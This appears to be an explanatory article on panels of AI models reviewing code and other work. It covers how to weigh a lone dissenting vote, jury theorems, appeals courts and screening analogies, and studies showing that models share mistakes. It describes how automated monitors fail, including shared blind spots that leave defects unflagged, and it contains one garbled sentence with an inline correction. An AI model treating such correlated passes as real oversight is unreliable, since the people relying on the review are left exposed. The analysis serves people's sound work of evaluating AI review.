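# What disagreement among automated reviewers reveals about hidden errors

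## Automated reviewers, panels and dissent

In automated review, AI models check work, much of it produced by other AI models. The reviewer, usually a large language model, receives an item such as a code change, an exam answer or a summary of a patient's record, and votes to pass or fail it, often with reasons. Several reviewers voting on the same item form a panel, and their votes sometimes split. A lone dissent is one vote against all the others. Whoever relies on the panel then has to work out whether the dissenter found a real fault in the item (a defect) or made a mistake.

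Suppose a software team has five models review a small change to its login service. Four approve it, but the fifth reports that the new code skips the password check for accounts with no email address. An engineer can release the change, hold it back, or pay for a slower, more careful review. She can't tell from the four-to-one vote alone whether four reviewers missed a defect or one misread sound code.

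An automated reviewer's complaint can be a real catch or a false alarm. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a live service, the kind that normally gets a quick approval, which the company's automated review flagged as critical. The change would have broken authentication, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it on their own. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an early attempt in which the company's engineers put a code change into a rough prompt and asked a model to find bugs. The model returned many vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that did not exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. Escalating every complaint would also be expensive. A routine review at Cloudflare now costs $1.19 on average, while Anthropic puts its deeper ones at $15 to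 $25.

### What a reviewer does

The general technique is called LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common forms: scoring a single response on a scale, comparing two responses and picking the better one, and rating a response against a reference answer. A pass-or-fail vote on a code change is the first form with a two-point scale. *Adversarial Review* (2026) includes a prompt for such a vote. The prompt tells the model to act as a senior software engineer, gives it the problem and the proposed change, and asks for bugs, logic errors and missed edge cases. The last line of the answer must either approve the change or ask for revisions and name the top issue.

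Some automated reviewers only read, while others can also open files, run commands and write their own tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) covers 810 reviews by reviewers of the second kind. How much a reviewer checks before it votes varies a good deal. At its low effort setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 33 correct code changes, 12 of them without a reasoning step. It also accepted 6 wrong changes without one. Every review that skipped reasoning ended in a pass. Because a pass may follow a thorough check or almost none, four passes don't necessarily mean that four reviewers checked the code carefully.

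### Measuring a reviewer

Four quantities describe how informative a reviewer's vote is, and the same experiment provides figures for all of them. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. Every patch had passed the ordinary tests, but by a stricter standard 55 were wrong and 35 correct.

The *base rate* is the share of items that have a defect before anyone votes. Among 6,973 Django patches that had passed the ordinary tests, Shen and colleagues counted 1,162 that failed stronger ones, or 16.7%. A batch of 1,000 such patches would therefore hold 167 defective and 833 sound ones. (The experiment's own 55 in 90 is no guide here, since the researchers chose that mix.)

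The *catch rate* is the share of defective items that a reviewer flags. Opus 5.5 at medium effort flagged 29 of the 55 wrong patches, or 53%. At that rate, it would flag 88 of 167 defective patches and pass the other 79. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that a reviewer flags. Opus 5.5's was 2 in 35, or about 6%, so it would flag 48 of the 833 sound patches.

| Per 1,000 patches | Flag | Pass | Total |
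|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 88 | 79 | 167 |
| Sound | 48 | 785 | 833 |
| Total | 136 | 864 | 1,000 |

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a vote, or a whole pattern of votes, is when there is a defect than when there is none. For a flag from this reviewer, it is 53% divided by just under 6%, or about 9. Multiplying the odds of a defect before the vote by this ratio gives the odds after it. Before the vote, the odds are 167 to 833, or roughly 1 to 5. After a flag, they are 88 to 48, or nearly 2 to 1. A pass has a likelihood ratio of about one half, so it lowers the odds to roughly 1 to 10.

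The base rate of defects matters as much as the reviewer's skill. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 patches of which only 10 are defective, it will flag about 5 of those and 57 sound ones, so about 11 in 12 flags will be false alarms.

These figures are rough. Two false alarms in 35 patches are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 2% to 19%, and across that range the likelihood ratio of a flag runs from about 3 to above 30. The catch rate is also uncertain because, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check something outside the scope of the original bug report. Some of the apparent misses may therefore have been correct passes.

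### Panels in use

Panels work at the largest scale in software. Cloudflare sends each code change to as many as seven AI reviewers, each assigned an area such as security, performance or documentation. A coordinating model then merges their findings, drops those it classifies as mistaken and issues a decision. In the 30 days to April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes, according to Cloudflare. Anthropic runs a team of agents on nearly all of its own code changes. The agents look for bugs in parallel and then try to filter out false positives. The company's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though this figure excludes any errors they did not notice.

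Medicine and law use panels mainly for grading. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) had ten models decide whether clinical summaries contained particular facts, and compared their joint verdict with the majority of seven physicians. On one set of summaries, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0% is chance level and 100% is perfect) was 81% for the panel and 67% for a single physician. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so it is safest to conclude only that the panel did about as well as one doctor. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for language models, also uses a panel to grade open-ended answers and checks the grades against clinicians' scores. In law, *GPBam* (2026) has three models from three developers grade German exam essays independently, partly to limit the influence of any one developer's preferences.

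These systems treat a lone flag differently. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies committees that accept machine-written database queries only when every judge agrees, so a single objection is enough to reject a query. Cloudflare's rules lean toward approval. One warning on an otherwise clean change lets it through with a comment, while any critical finding blocks it. Cloudflare's reviewers are also specialists. A pass from the documentation reviewer is hardly evidence against a security flaw, so when only the security reviewer raises a flag, the others have not really disagreed. The engineer in the opening case faces a harder question, because all five of her reviewers had the same job.

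### Why people expected a panel to beat one judge

The case for panels of models took its present form in 2024, when the usual practice was to have one large model, typically OpenAI's GPT-4, do all the judging. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 favoured its own model family, ranking another version of GPT-4 second when human voters had ranked it fourth. They proposed a "panel of LLM evaluators" and built one from three smaller models, each from a different company. The models scored independently, and their scores were combined by voting or averaging. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.76, against 0.63 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run.

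The result was less clear-cut than that comparison suggests. On another of the three question sets, one panel member alone slightly outscored the whole panel. GPT-4's score also rose from 0.63 to 0.73 once the researchers added an instruction not to overthink, so much of its deficit came from the prompt. Still, the reasoning was attractive. Models from different developers should have different quirks, and pooling their votes should cancel them out.

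*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, a 2025 paper on how consistently models judge, reports that panels improved performance by up to 15%.

[Correction: the paragraph just above has a garbled sentence. This one replaces it.]

Later work gave it some support. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that panels improved judging by up to 15%. *SWR-Bench* (2025) ran an AI reviewer several times on the same code change and merged the reports. The merged report found more of the true defects, so some of the reviews had caught faults that others missed.

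The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the correct answer, and the voters' errors are independent of one another, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

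If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five reviewers the figure is 83.7%, and with nine it is 90.1%.

The first condition is easier to break than it looks. If each of five voters is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 32% of the time, so voting makes things worse. A code reviewer can be right about most patches overall but wrong about most defective ones. At the base rate above, Opus 5.5 at low effort would give the right verdict on 84% of all patches, yet it caught only 18 of the 55 defective ones. A majority of five independent reviewers with that catch rate would flag just 20% of defective patches. Most of the defective patches that drew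 any flags would draw only one or two, and a majority vote would discard them.

Reviewers are independent if, among defective items, one reviewer's miss does not make another's more likely. GitHub pairs a coding model with a reviewer from a different developer because, it argues, a model checking its own work keeps the same blind spots. Using different developers may not be enough to make reviewers independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found errors so correlated that nine models provided about as much information as two independent voters. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found a similar figure for 32 models.

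### The comparison with appeals courts

Researchers have studied split panels for far longer in courts than in software, and the closest parallel is the U.S. federal courts of appeals. A party that loses a trial in one of the 94 district courts can usually appeal. The U.S. Courts website lists 13 courts of appeals, twelve for regions (the circuits) and one for particular types of case. They range from six judges on the First Circuit to 29 on the Ninth, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *U.S. Federal Courts 101*.

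A panel of three judges, drawn at random from the full court, hears nearly every case and decides by majority vote, so at most one judge can dissent from the outcome. That judge may publish a written dissent but does not have to. A majority of the court's active judges can then order a rehearing before the full court, called en banc review. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2015), in *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy*, report that this happens in about 1% of cases and stress how burdensome it is.

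Like the engineer, the full court cannot re-examine everything, and a dissent is one of the few easy-to-spot clues to which decisions deserve a second look. Courts also record the information needed to study dissent: who sat on the panel, how each judge voted, whether the full court stepped in and whether it reversed. Because panels are drawn at random and twenty-nine judges can form 3,654 different panels of three, researchers can observe the same judge alongside many different colleagues.

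The parallel has limits, partly because judges may disagree about values. Beim and colleagues model cases as points on a line, for instance by how intrusive a police search was, and give each judge their own threshold at which the preferred ruling changes. Two judges can agree on every fact of a search and still vote differently, without either having overlooked anything. Judges also sometimes keep quiet when they disagree, which Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013) call dissent aversion in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*. A unanimous ruling therefore does not prove that all three judges agreed.

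Often, too, there is no fact about who was right. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, identify the existence of an objectively correct answer as the main metaphysical assumption behind results like Condorcet's. A legal question may have no such answer. When the full court reverses a panel, it may be correcting a technical mistake or imposing its own preference, and the reversal alone does not show which. With code, someone can usually run the program to see whether it fails, but even then, what counts as defective can change. Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 patches against written rules and changed the labels of 11. Eight went from wrong to correct, seven of them because the failing test required a detail that the bug report had not specified.

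## How much one dissenting vote should raise suspicion

The engineer in the opening case has four passes and one flag. How worried she should be depends on how common defects are, how often her reviewers catch them, how often they flag sound code, and how many reviewers voted. She can use these numbers to calculate the probability of a defect. In some panels, a defect is less likely after a vote with only one flag than it was before anyone voted.

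### The formula

Let *s* be the catch rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *n* the number of reviewers, and suppose for now that all the reviewers have the same rates. Suppose also that they are independent, on sound items as well as on defective ones. (Real panels often break this assumption, and Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give a three-judge example in which the dependence reverses what the votes mean.)

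If the item is defective, a particular reviewer flags it with probability s, and the other n − 1 all pass it with probability (1 − s)^(n − 1). If the item is sound, the same pattern has probability f × (1 − f)^(n − 1). Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a lone flag:

(s / f) × ((1 − s) / (1 − f))^(n − 1)

Any of the n reviewers could have been the dissenter, but that multiplies both probabilities by n and so cancels out.

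The first factor, s / f, is how much the flag raises the odds of a defect. It is large when reviewers flag defective items much more often than sound ones. The second factor lowers the odds to account for the reviewers who passed the item. A competent reviewer passes defective items less often than sound ones, so each pass multiplies the odds of a defect by a number below one. The size of that reduction depends mainly on the catch rate. A reviewer who misses most defects passes nearly everything, so one more pass from such a reviewer is weak evidence that the item is sound.

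For k flags among n reviewers, the ratio becomes (s / f)^k × ((1 − s) / (1 − f))^(n − k). *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) derives an equivalent formula for juries whose members recognise guilt and innocence with different accuracy.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports a catch rate of about 25%, a false-alarm rate of about 4% and a base rate of about 7.5% for models judging feedback on students' code. At these rates, a flag multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.25 / 0.04, or 6.25, and a pass multiplies them by 0.75 / 0.96, or about 0.78. One flag and four passes multiply them by about 2.3. The odds were 7.5 to 92.5 before the vote, so the probability of a defect rises from 7.5% to about 16%. If all five reviewers pass the item, the probability falls to about 2%.

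The same result in counts, for a panel of five that reviews 10,000 items:

| Flags | Defective | Sound | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 7,542 | 2% |
| One | 297 | 1,571 | 16% |
| Two or more | 275 | 137 | 67% |
| Total | 750 | 9,250 | 7.5% |

When only one reviewer flags an item, the flag is a false alarm about five times in six. Yet these items contain 40% of all defects, slightly more than the items flagged by two or more reviewers.

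At these rates, replacing a pass with a flag multiplies the odds of a defect by 8, so the probability of a defect is 60% when two of five reviewers flag and 92% when three do.

### The effect of panel size

Adding reviewers makes a lone flag weaker, because each extra colleague who passes the item cuts the odds of a defect by another 22%.

| Reviewers | Likelihood ratio of a lone flag | Probability of a defect after a lone flag | Probability after no flags |
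|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 34% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 24% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 0.87 | 6.6% | 0.9% |
| 14 | 0.25 | 2.0% | 0.3% |

When exactly one reviewer flags an item, the probability of a defect rises above the base rate of 7.5% in panels of up to eight reviewers, but falls below it in panels of nine or more. In a panel of 14, a defective item draws 3.5 flags on average and a sound one about half a flag. A third of sound items therefore get exactly one flag, compared with only 8% of defective items.

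Even in the panel of 14, an item with one flag is several times as likely to be defective as an item with none. But the 13 passes make a defect very unlikely, and one flag isn't enough to offset them.

A team that escalates every item with at least one flag therefore changes its standard whenever it adds reviewers, perhaps without noticing. *Split the Labor* (2026) proves more generally that when a system counts votes from several sources, a fixed vote threshold represents a lower probability as the number of sources grows. At the rates used here, two flags among 14 reviewers give a probability of 14%, roughly the same as one flag among five.

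### The effect of accuracy

If the catch rate rises to 90% and the false-alarm rate stays at 4%, a flag becomes stronger evidence, multiplying the odds of a defect by 22.5 instead of 6.25. But each pass now divides the odds by almost ten, and a lone flag in a panel of five comes with four passes. The combined likelihood ratio drops to about 0.003 and the probability of a defect to about 0.02%, because at least one of the other four reviewers would almost certainly have caught a real defect too.

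A better catch rate does not always make a lone flag more credible. For a given false-alarm rate, the ratio is highest when the catch rate s equals 1 / n, where n is the number of reviewers. In a panel of five, that means each reviewer catches a fifth of the defects. At a catch rate of 50%, the ratio for a lone flag in the same panel is slightly below 1.

A higher false-alarm rate makes a lone flag weaker evidence of a defect until the rate reaches 1 / n, or 20% in a panel of five. Beyond that the ratio rises again, because reviewers who flag so much sound code seldom leave a sound item with only one flag. With the catch rate back at 25%, one flag among five would put the probability of a defect at 26% if the false-alarm rate were 2%, and at 10% if it were 8%. At a rate of around 15%, the flag would no longer raise the probability.

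Many discussions of voting assume that each voter is equally accurate in both directions. If reviewers judge defective and sound items correctly with the same probability p, then s = p and f = 1 − p, and the likelihood ratio of a lone flag simplifies to

((1 − p) / p)^(n − 2)

For reviewers who do better than chance, (1 − p) / p is less than 1. With two reviewers, the exponent is zero, so the flag and the pass cancel exactly. With three or more, the ratio is below 1, so a lone flag leaves the probability of a defect below the base rate. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, the ratio is 1/4 with three reviewers and 1/64 with five.

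This is a special case of a result that goes back to Condorcet. List shows that when voters are equally accurate in both directions, only the margin between the two sides matters. A jury that votes 507 to 493 supports its verdict slightly more strongly than one that votes 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that when 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time split 8 to 6, the majority is right 84.5% of the time. Two such advisers who agree are right exactly as often, if both answers were equally likely beforehand. When the voters' accuracy is unknown and has to be estimated from the votes themselves, *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (Romeijn and Atkinson) shows that the size of the panel matters as well as the margin.

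Under the symmetric model, lone dissents are noise. They are also common. Five independent reviewers who are each right 90% of the time will split four to one on about a third of all items. A lone flag deserves more attention when reviewers miss many errors but rarely raise false alarms, because a flag is then strong evidence of an error and the other reviewers' passes do little to offset it.

Some current reviewers fit that description and others don't. The rates that Shen and colleagues measured on Django patches can go straight into the formula, with their base rate of 16.7% and a panel of five:

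| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a lone flag | Probability of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 33% | 6% | 1.5 | 23% |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 53% | 6% | 0.58 | 10% |
| Haiku 5.5, low effort | 22% | 6% | 1.8 | 27% |
| Haiku 5.5, medium effort | 36% | 20% | 0.73 | 13% |

With both models, a lone flag among five reviewers raises suspicion of a defect at low effort but slightly lowers it at medium effort. Opus catches many more defects at medium effort, so each pass is stronger evidence against a defect. Haiku also catches more, but its false alarms rise from 2 in 35 to 7 in 35, so each flag is weaker evidence of one. The table treats the five reviewers as independent, which five copies of one model would not be. The ratios are also rough. If the true false-alarm rate of Opus at low effort were 19%, the top of its plausible range, its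 ratio would fall from 1.5 to about 0.8.

How much a flag should raise suspicion also depends on the task. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) tested six models on short Python and Java programs. After corrections to the benchmark's labels, the models accepted only 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. At those rates, a flag multiplies the odds of a defect by about 27, but a pass divides them by nearly 100. Even with just two reviewers, one flag and one pass would make a defect less likely than it was before the reviews.

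### Unequal reviewers and specialists

When reviewers have different values of s and f, each vote needs its own factor based on that reviewer's rates, which is s / f for the one who flagged the item and (1 − s) / (1 − f) for each one who passed it. The right level of suspicion then depends on who cast each vote as well as on the vote count.

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge the same 3,241 programs, of which 80.4% were correct. The strictest model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, rejected 52.6% of them, while the most lenient, GLM-5-Turbo, rejected 10.5%. Combined with each model's overall accuracy, these rates imply that GLM caught about 44% of the wrong programs and flagged about 2% of the correct ones, while Doubao caught about 78% of the wrong programs and flagged about 46% of the correct ones. A flag from GLM therefore multiplies the odds of a defect by about 19, and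 a flag from Doubao by about 1.7.

Claude Haiku's rates lie between those of GLM and Doubao. If the three form a panel and are treated as independent, a vote of one flag against two passes can raise or lower the probability that a program is wrong, depending on which model flags it. The probability rises from 19.6% to about 52% if only GLM flags the program, and falls to about 12% if only Doubao does.

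A specialist is an extreme case of unequal ability. Suppose that only one of the five reviewers can recognise an authentication flaw. When the code has such a flaw, the other four vote just as they would on sound code, so each of their passes has a factor of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. At the earlier rates, the specialist's flag keeps its factor of 6.25 however many colleagues pass the item. With a base rate of 7.5%, the probability of a flaw would be 34%, compared with 16% for a single flag from a panel of five equally able reviewers and 2% for one from a panel of 14.

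However, the right base rate is the one for authentication flaws alone. If they are a fifth of all defects, so that 1.5% of items have one, the specialist's flag raises the probability of an authentication flaw to only about 9%. The engineer therefore has to find out what kind of fault the dissenting reviewer flagged before she counts the four passes as evidence against it, and then use the base rate for that kind of fault.

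When reviewers look for different things, most issues may be flagged by only one of them. *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) tested AI reviewers with four different outlooks, one of them sceptical, on 50 proposed code changes. Only 8.3% of the distinct issues were flagged by more than one reviewer, so ignoring lone flags would have discarded the other 91.7%.

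It is less certain how many of those were real. *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* reports no false positives, but its author alone made that judgement.

Passes from other specialists are sometimes evidence against a flag. Ben-Yashar, Koh and Nitzan (2012), in *Is Specialization Desirable in Committee Decision Making?*, model an investment committee in which each expert looks at one aspect of a project, such as its technology or its market, and infers from that whether the whole project is good. A favourable view of the market is then some evidence against the technologist's objection. The same could hold for code if careless programmers tend to produce both poor documentation and security flaws. But a pass from the documentation reviewer would do little to offset a security flag unless that link were strong.

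### One pass among many flags

The reverse split, one pass against n − 1 flags, has the likelihood ratio (s / f)^(n − 1) × (1 − s) / (1 − f). With a catch rate s of 25% and a false-alarm rate f of 4%, the lone pass hardly matters. Four flags and one pass multiply the odds of a defect by about 1,200, raising its probability to 99%.

When reviewers often reject correct work but rarely miss bugs, a single vote to pass is useful evidence that the work is correct. Mahmud (2026) found this pattern in *RTLReviewBench*, where 12 models reviewing hardware designs written in Verilog wrongly rejected more than five correct designs for every bug they missed. According to Farrag's summary, the models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of buggy ones.

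Suppose five independent reviewers are at the harsh end of both ranges, each flagging 59% of sound designs and missing 3.5% of defective ones. A flag from one of them multiplies the odds of a defect by only 1.6, while a pass divides them by nearly 12. Four flags and one pass together multiply the odds by about 0.6. If half the designs are defective, as in Mahmud's matched pairs, a design that four of the five reviewers reject has only a 38% chance of being defective.

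### Why a low probability can still justify a look

In the panel of five with the original rates, an item with a lone flag still has an 84% chance of being sound. The engineer may want to check it anyway, because about one in six items with a lone flag is defective, compared with one in 43 items with no flags. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how much harm a missed defect would do.

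The odds are lower in breast-cancer screening. In Norway's programme, two readers assess each mammogram independently, and a consensus step determines which women to recall for further tests. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 examinations.

*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports 8,810 screenings that led to a recall after only one reader had flagged the image. Cancer was found in 697 of these (7.9%), compared with 21% of recalls where both readers had flagged the image. Recalling women only when both readers had flagged the image would have missed 23% of the cancers that the screening found.

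These 8,810 cases had already survived the consensus step, so the chance of cancer after a single flag alone must have been lower. An English audit, *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011), includes the cases that a third reader dismissed. It counted 5,635 split readings over two screening rounds. The third reader recalled 1,519 of the women, and 128 had cancer, which is 2.3% of the original splits. Of these cancers, 61% measured 15 mm or less, compared with 48% of those on which the first two readers had agreed.

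A closer look can also show that a supposed false alarm was correct. Farrag examined 135 programs that the benchmark labeled correct but that at least one of the six models had rejected. Earlier checks had already found defects in 38 of them, and Farrag found defects in another 39. In 29 of those 39, a model that rejected the program had named the actual defect. Many of the 39 failed only at numeric limits, such as when an integer grew too large. After Farrag corrected the labels, the models' measured false-alarm rate fell from 10.6% to 3.7%, which nearly triples the weight of each flag in the formula.

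## Shared mistakes and the errors no reviewer flags

The formula for a lone flag holds only if reviewers make their mistakes independently, and AI reviewers often don't. If the engineer's five models learned from much the same code and overlook the same kinds of bug, four passes are much weaker evidence that the code is correct than four independent checks would be. Shared mistakes also leave some defects with no flags at all, so the vote can't reveal them.

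### Error correlation and the effective number of reviewers

The phi coefficient, written φ, measures how far two reviewers are wrong on the same items. If their error rates are p and q, and both are wrong on a share b of all items, then

φ = (b − pq) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If two reviewers with error rates p and q make errors independently, they are both wrong on a share pq of the items, and φ is zero. If they are wrong on exactly the same items, φ is 1. Suppose two reviewers are each wrong on 30 items out of 100. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 9. If they are both wrong on 17, φ is (0.17 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.38.

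The effective number of reviewers turns this into a count. For n reviewers with an average φ across all pairs, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey research. Ten people from one street tend to give similar answers, so interviewing them yields less information than interviewing ten strangers. The average of n independent votes has variance v / n, where v is the variance of a single vote. If every pair of votes has correlation φ, the variance grows to v(1 + (n − 1)φ) / n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

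With a φ of 0.38, five reviewers are equivalent to 5 / 2.52, or about 2.0, independent ones. Ten are equivalent to about 2.3, and a panel of any size cannot exceed 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6.

The effective number can't simply replace n in the formula for a lone flag, because it doesn't distinguish shared misses from shared false alarms. Consider again the five reviewers checking 10,000 items, with a base rate of 7.5%, a catch rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. Suppose half of the 750 defects lie in a blind spot that all five share, so they flag these defects no more often than sound work. Each reviewer flags the other defects 46% of the time, which keeps the overall catch rate at 25%.

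| Flags | Defects, independent reviewers | Defects, shared blind spot | Share defective, independent | Share defective, blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 323 | 2% | 4% |
| One | 297 | 137 | 16% | 8% |
| Two or more | 275 | 290 | 67% | 68% |

The correlation between two reviewers' misses is only 0.24 here, yet the number of defects that no reviewer flags nearly doubles. A lone flag also becomes half as strong as evidence, so the probability of a defect after one flag is barely above the base rate. This is because fewer defects get exactly one flag: those outside the blind spot usually get two or more, while those inside it usually get none.

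### Nine models worth about two votes

Kohli measured error correlation in a panel of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. On two of the three main datasets, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. On the third, they chose between two hypotheses. One hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The 1,000 items from each dataset included equal numbers with low, medium and high disagreement among the labelers.

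On the first dataset, MNLI, φ averaged 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. They were worth 2.35 and 2.48 on the other two datasets. All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas independent models with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

The majority label was correct on 72.0% of MNLI items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation of independent models with the same individual error patterns, the majority was correct on about 94% of MNLI items. On the other two datasets, the best single model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

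Models could fail together because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by grouping items by how much the 100 people disagreed, and attributed only about 7% of the gap to shared difficulty, or 13.5% with a finer grouping. The true share could be larger, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to which items are hard for a language model.

Adding models helped little. Panels of five were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average, and at this level of correlation even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.56. Removing one model raised the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases.

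Choosing models from different developers didn't reliably help either. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with the highest correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (φ = 0.60). When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each developer, the effective number fell to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels changed almost nothing. Asking the models to reason step by step (chain-of-thought) raised φ to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to the more accurate models raised the majority's accuracy by only 0.2 points, even though the weights were calculated using the correct labels.

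People's errors were less alike. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to four to six independent votes. The estimate is based on labels drawn at random from the pool of 100, so it treats the annotators as interchangeable.

### Accuracy at each vote split

Kohli also reports accuracy by the entropy of the nine votes, a measure of how spread out they are. Each two-way split has its own entropy value, so the vote counts can be recovered from it. The last column here is calculated from the first two figures in each row, and the bottom row by subtraction.

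| Vote on MNLI | Items | Majority right | Expected if independent | Majority wrong (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | 100.0% | 29 |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% | 38 |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% | 49 |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% | 51 |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% | 62 |
| Three-way splits | 111 | about 54% | | about 51 |

The error rate more than doubles, from 9.1% when no model dissents to 21.3% when one does. Given the sample sizes, the plausible ranges are roughly 6% to 13% and 16% to 28%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Even with one dissent, the majority is still right about four times in five.

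The dissenter is therefore right at most about one time in five. The true figure could be lower because, with three possible labels, the majority and the dissenter can both be wrong. The models split between the two wrong labels on about 22 of the 51 items that every model got wrong.

The panel was wrong on 28% of all items, so an 8–1 vote is less risky than average but riskier than a unanimous vote. Large panels of independent reviewers show the same ordering, but independent models with these error rates would almost never be wrong at 8–1. Anyone who assumed independence would therefore dismiss the dissent as noise.

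About 29 of the panel's 280 errors were unanimous, so checking all 681 split votes more closely would have missed them.

Kohli acknowledges that these rates may not carry over to code review. A third of the items were ones on which people disagreed most, and 36 of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong came from that third. So some of the "errors" were readings that many people shared. The ordering of unanimous votes, lone dissents and close splits is the finding most likely to transfer, since the exact percentages depend on the items and the models.

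### Do stronger or more varied models share fewer mistakes?

Other studies suggest that greater accuracy does not by itself make models more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often. Pairs of accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for developer and, where known, architecture.

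Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of this pattern. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the overlap expected from accuracy alone. They compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, and the more accurate groups had more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explained little of the trend.

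Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. On the multiple-choice version of the test, a Llama model from Meta scored 51% and a Qwen model from Alibaba scored 41%, but a larger Qwen model rated the Llama model 67% correct and the smaller Qwen 71%. If a model writes a team's code, a reviewer may therefore share blind spots with that model as well as with the other reviewers.

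Both studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested more recent models and asked whether a reviewer of a different design would make different mistakes. Their main example was Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They selected its 84 most confident errors on graded scales and gave the same cases to three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

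More expensive models from the same three developers repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. No jury that pooled the judges' verdicts was clearly more accurate than its best single judge. The human labels may account for some of the overlap, since the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors that had ratings from several people.

Using models from different developers seems to help somewhat in finding faults in a document. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Of the planted errors found by at least one of two sessions, both sessions found 52% to 62% when they used the same model, and 37% to 46% when they used models from different developers. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did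 nearly as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer.

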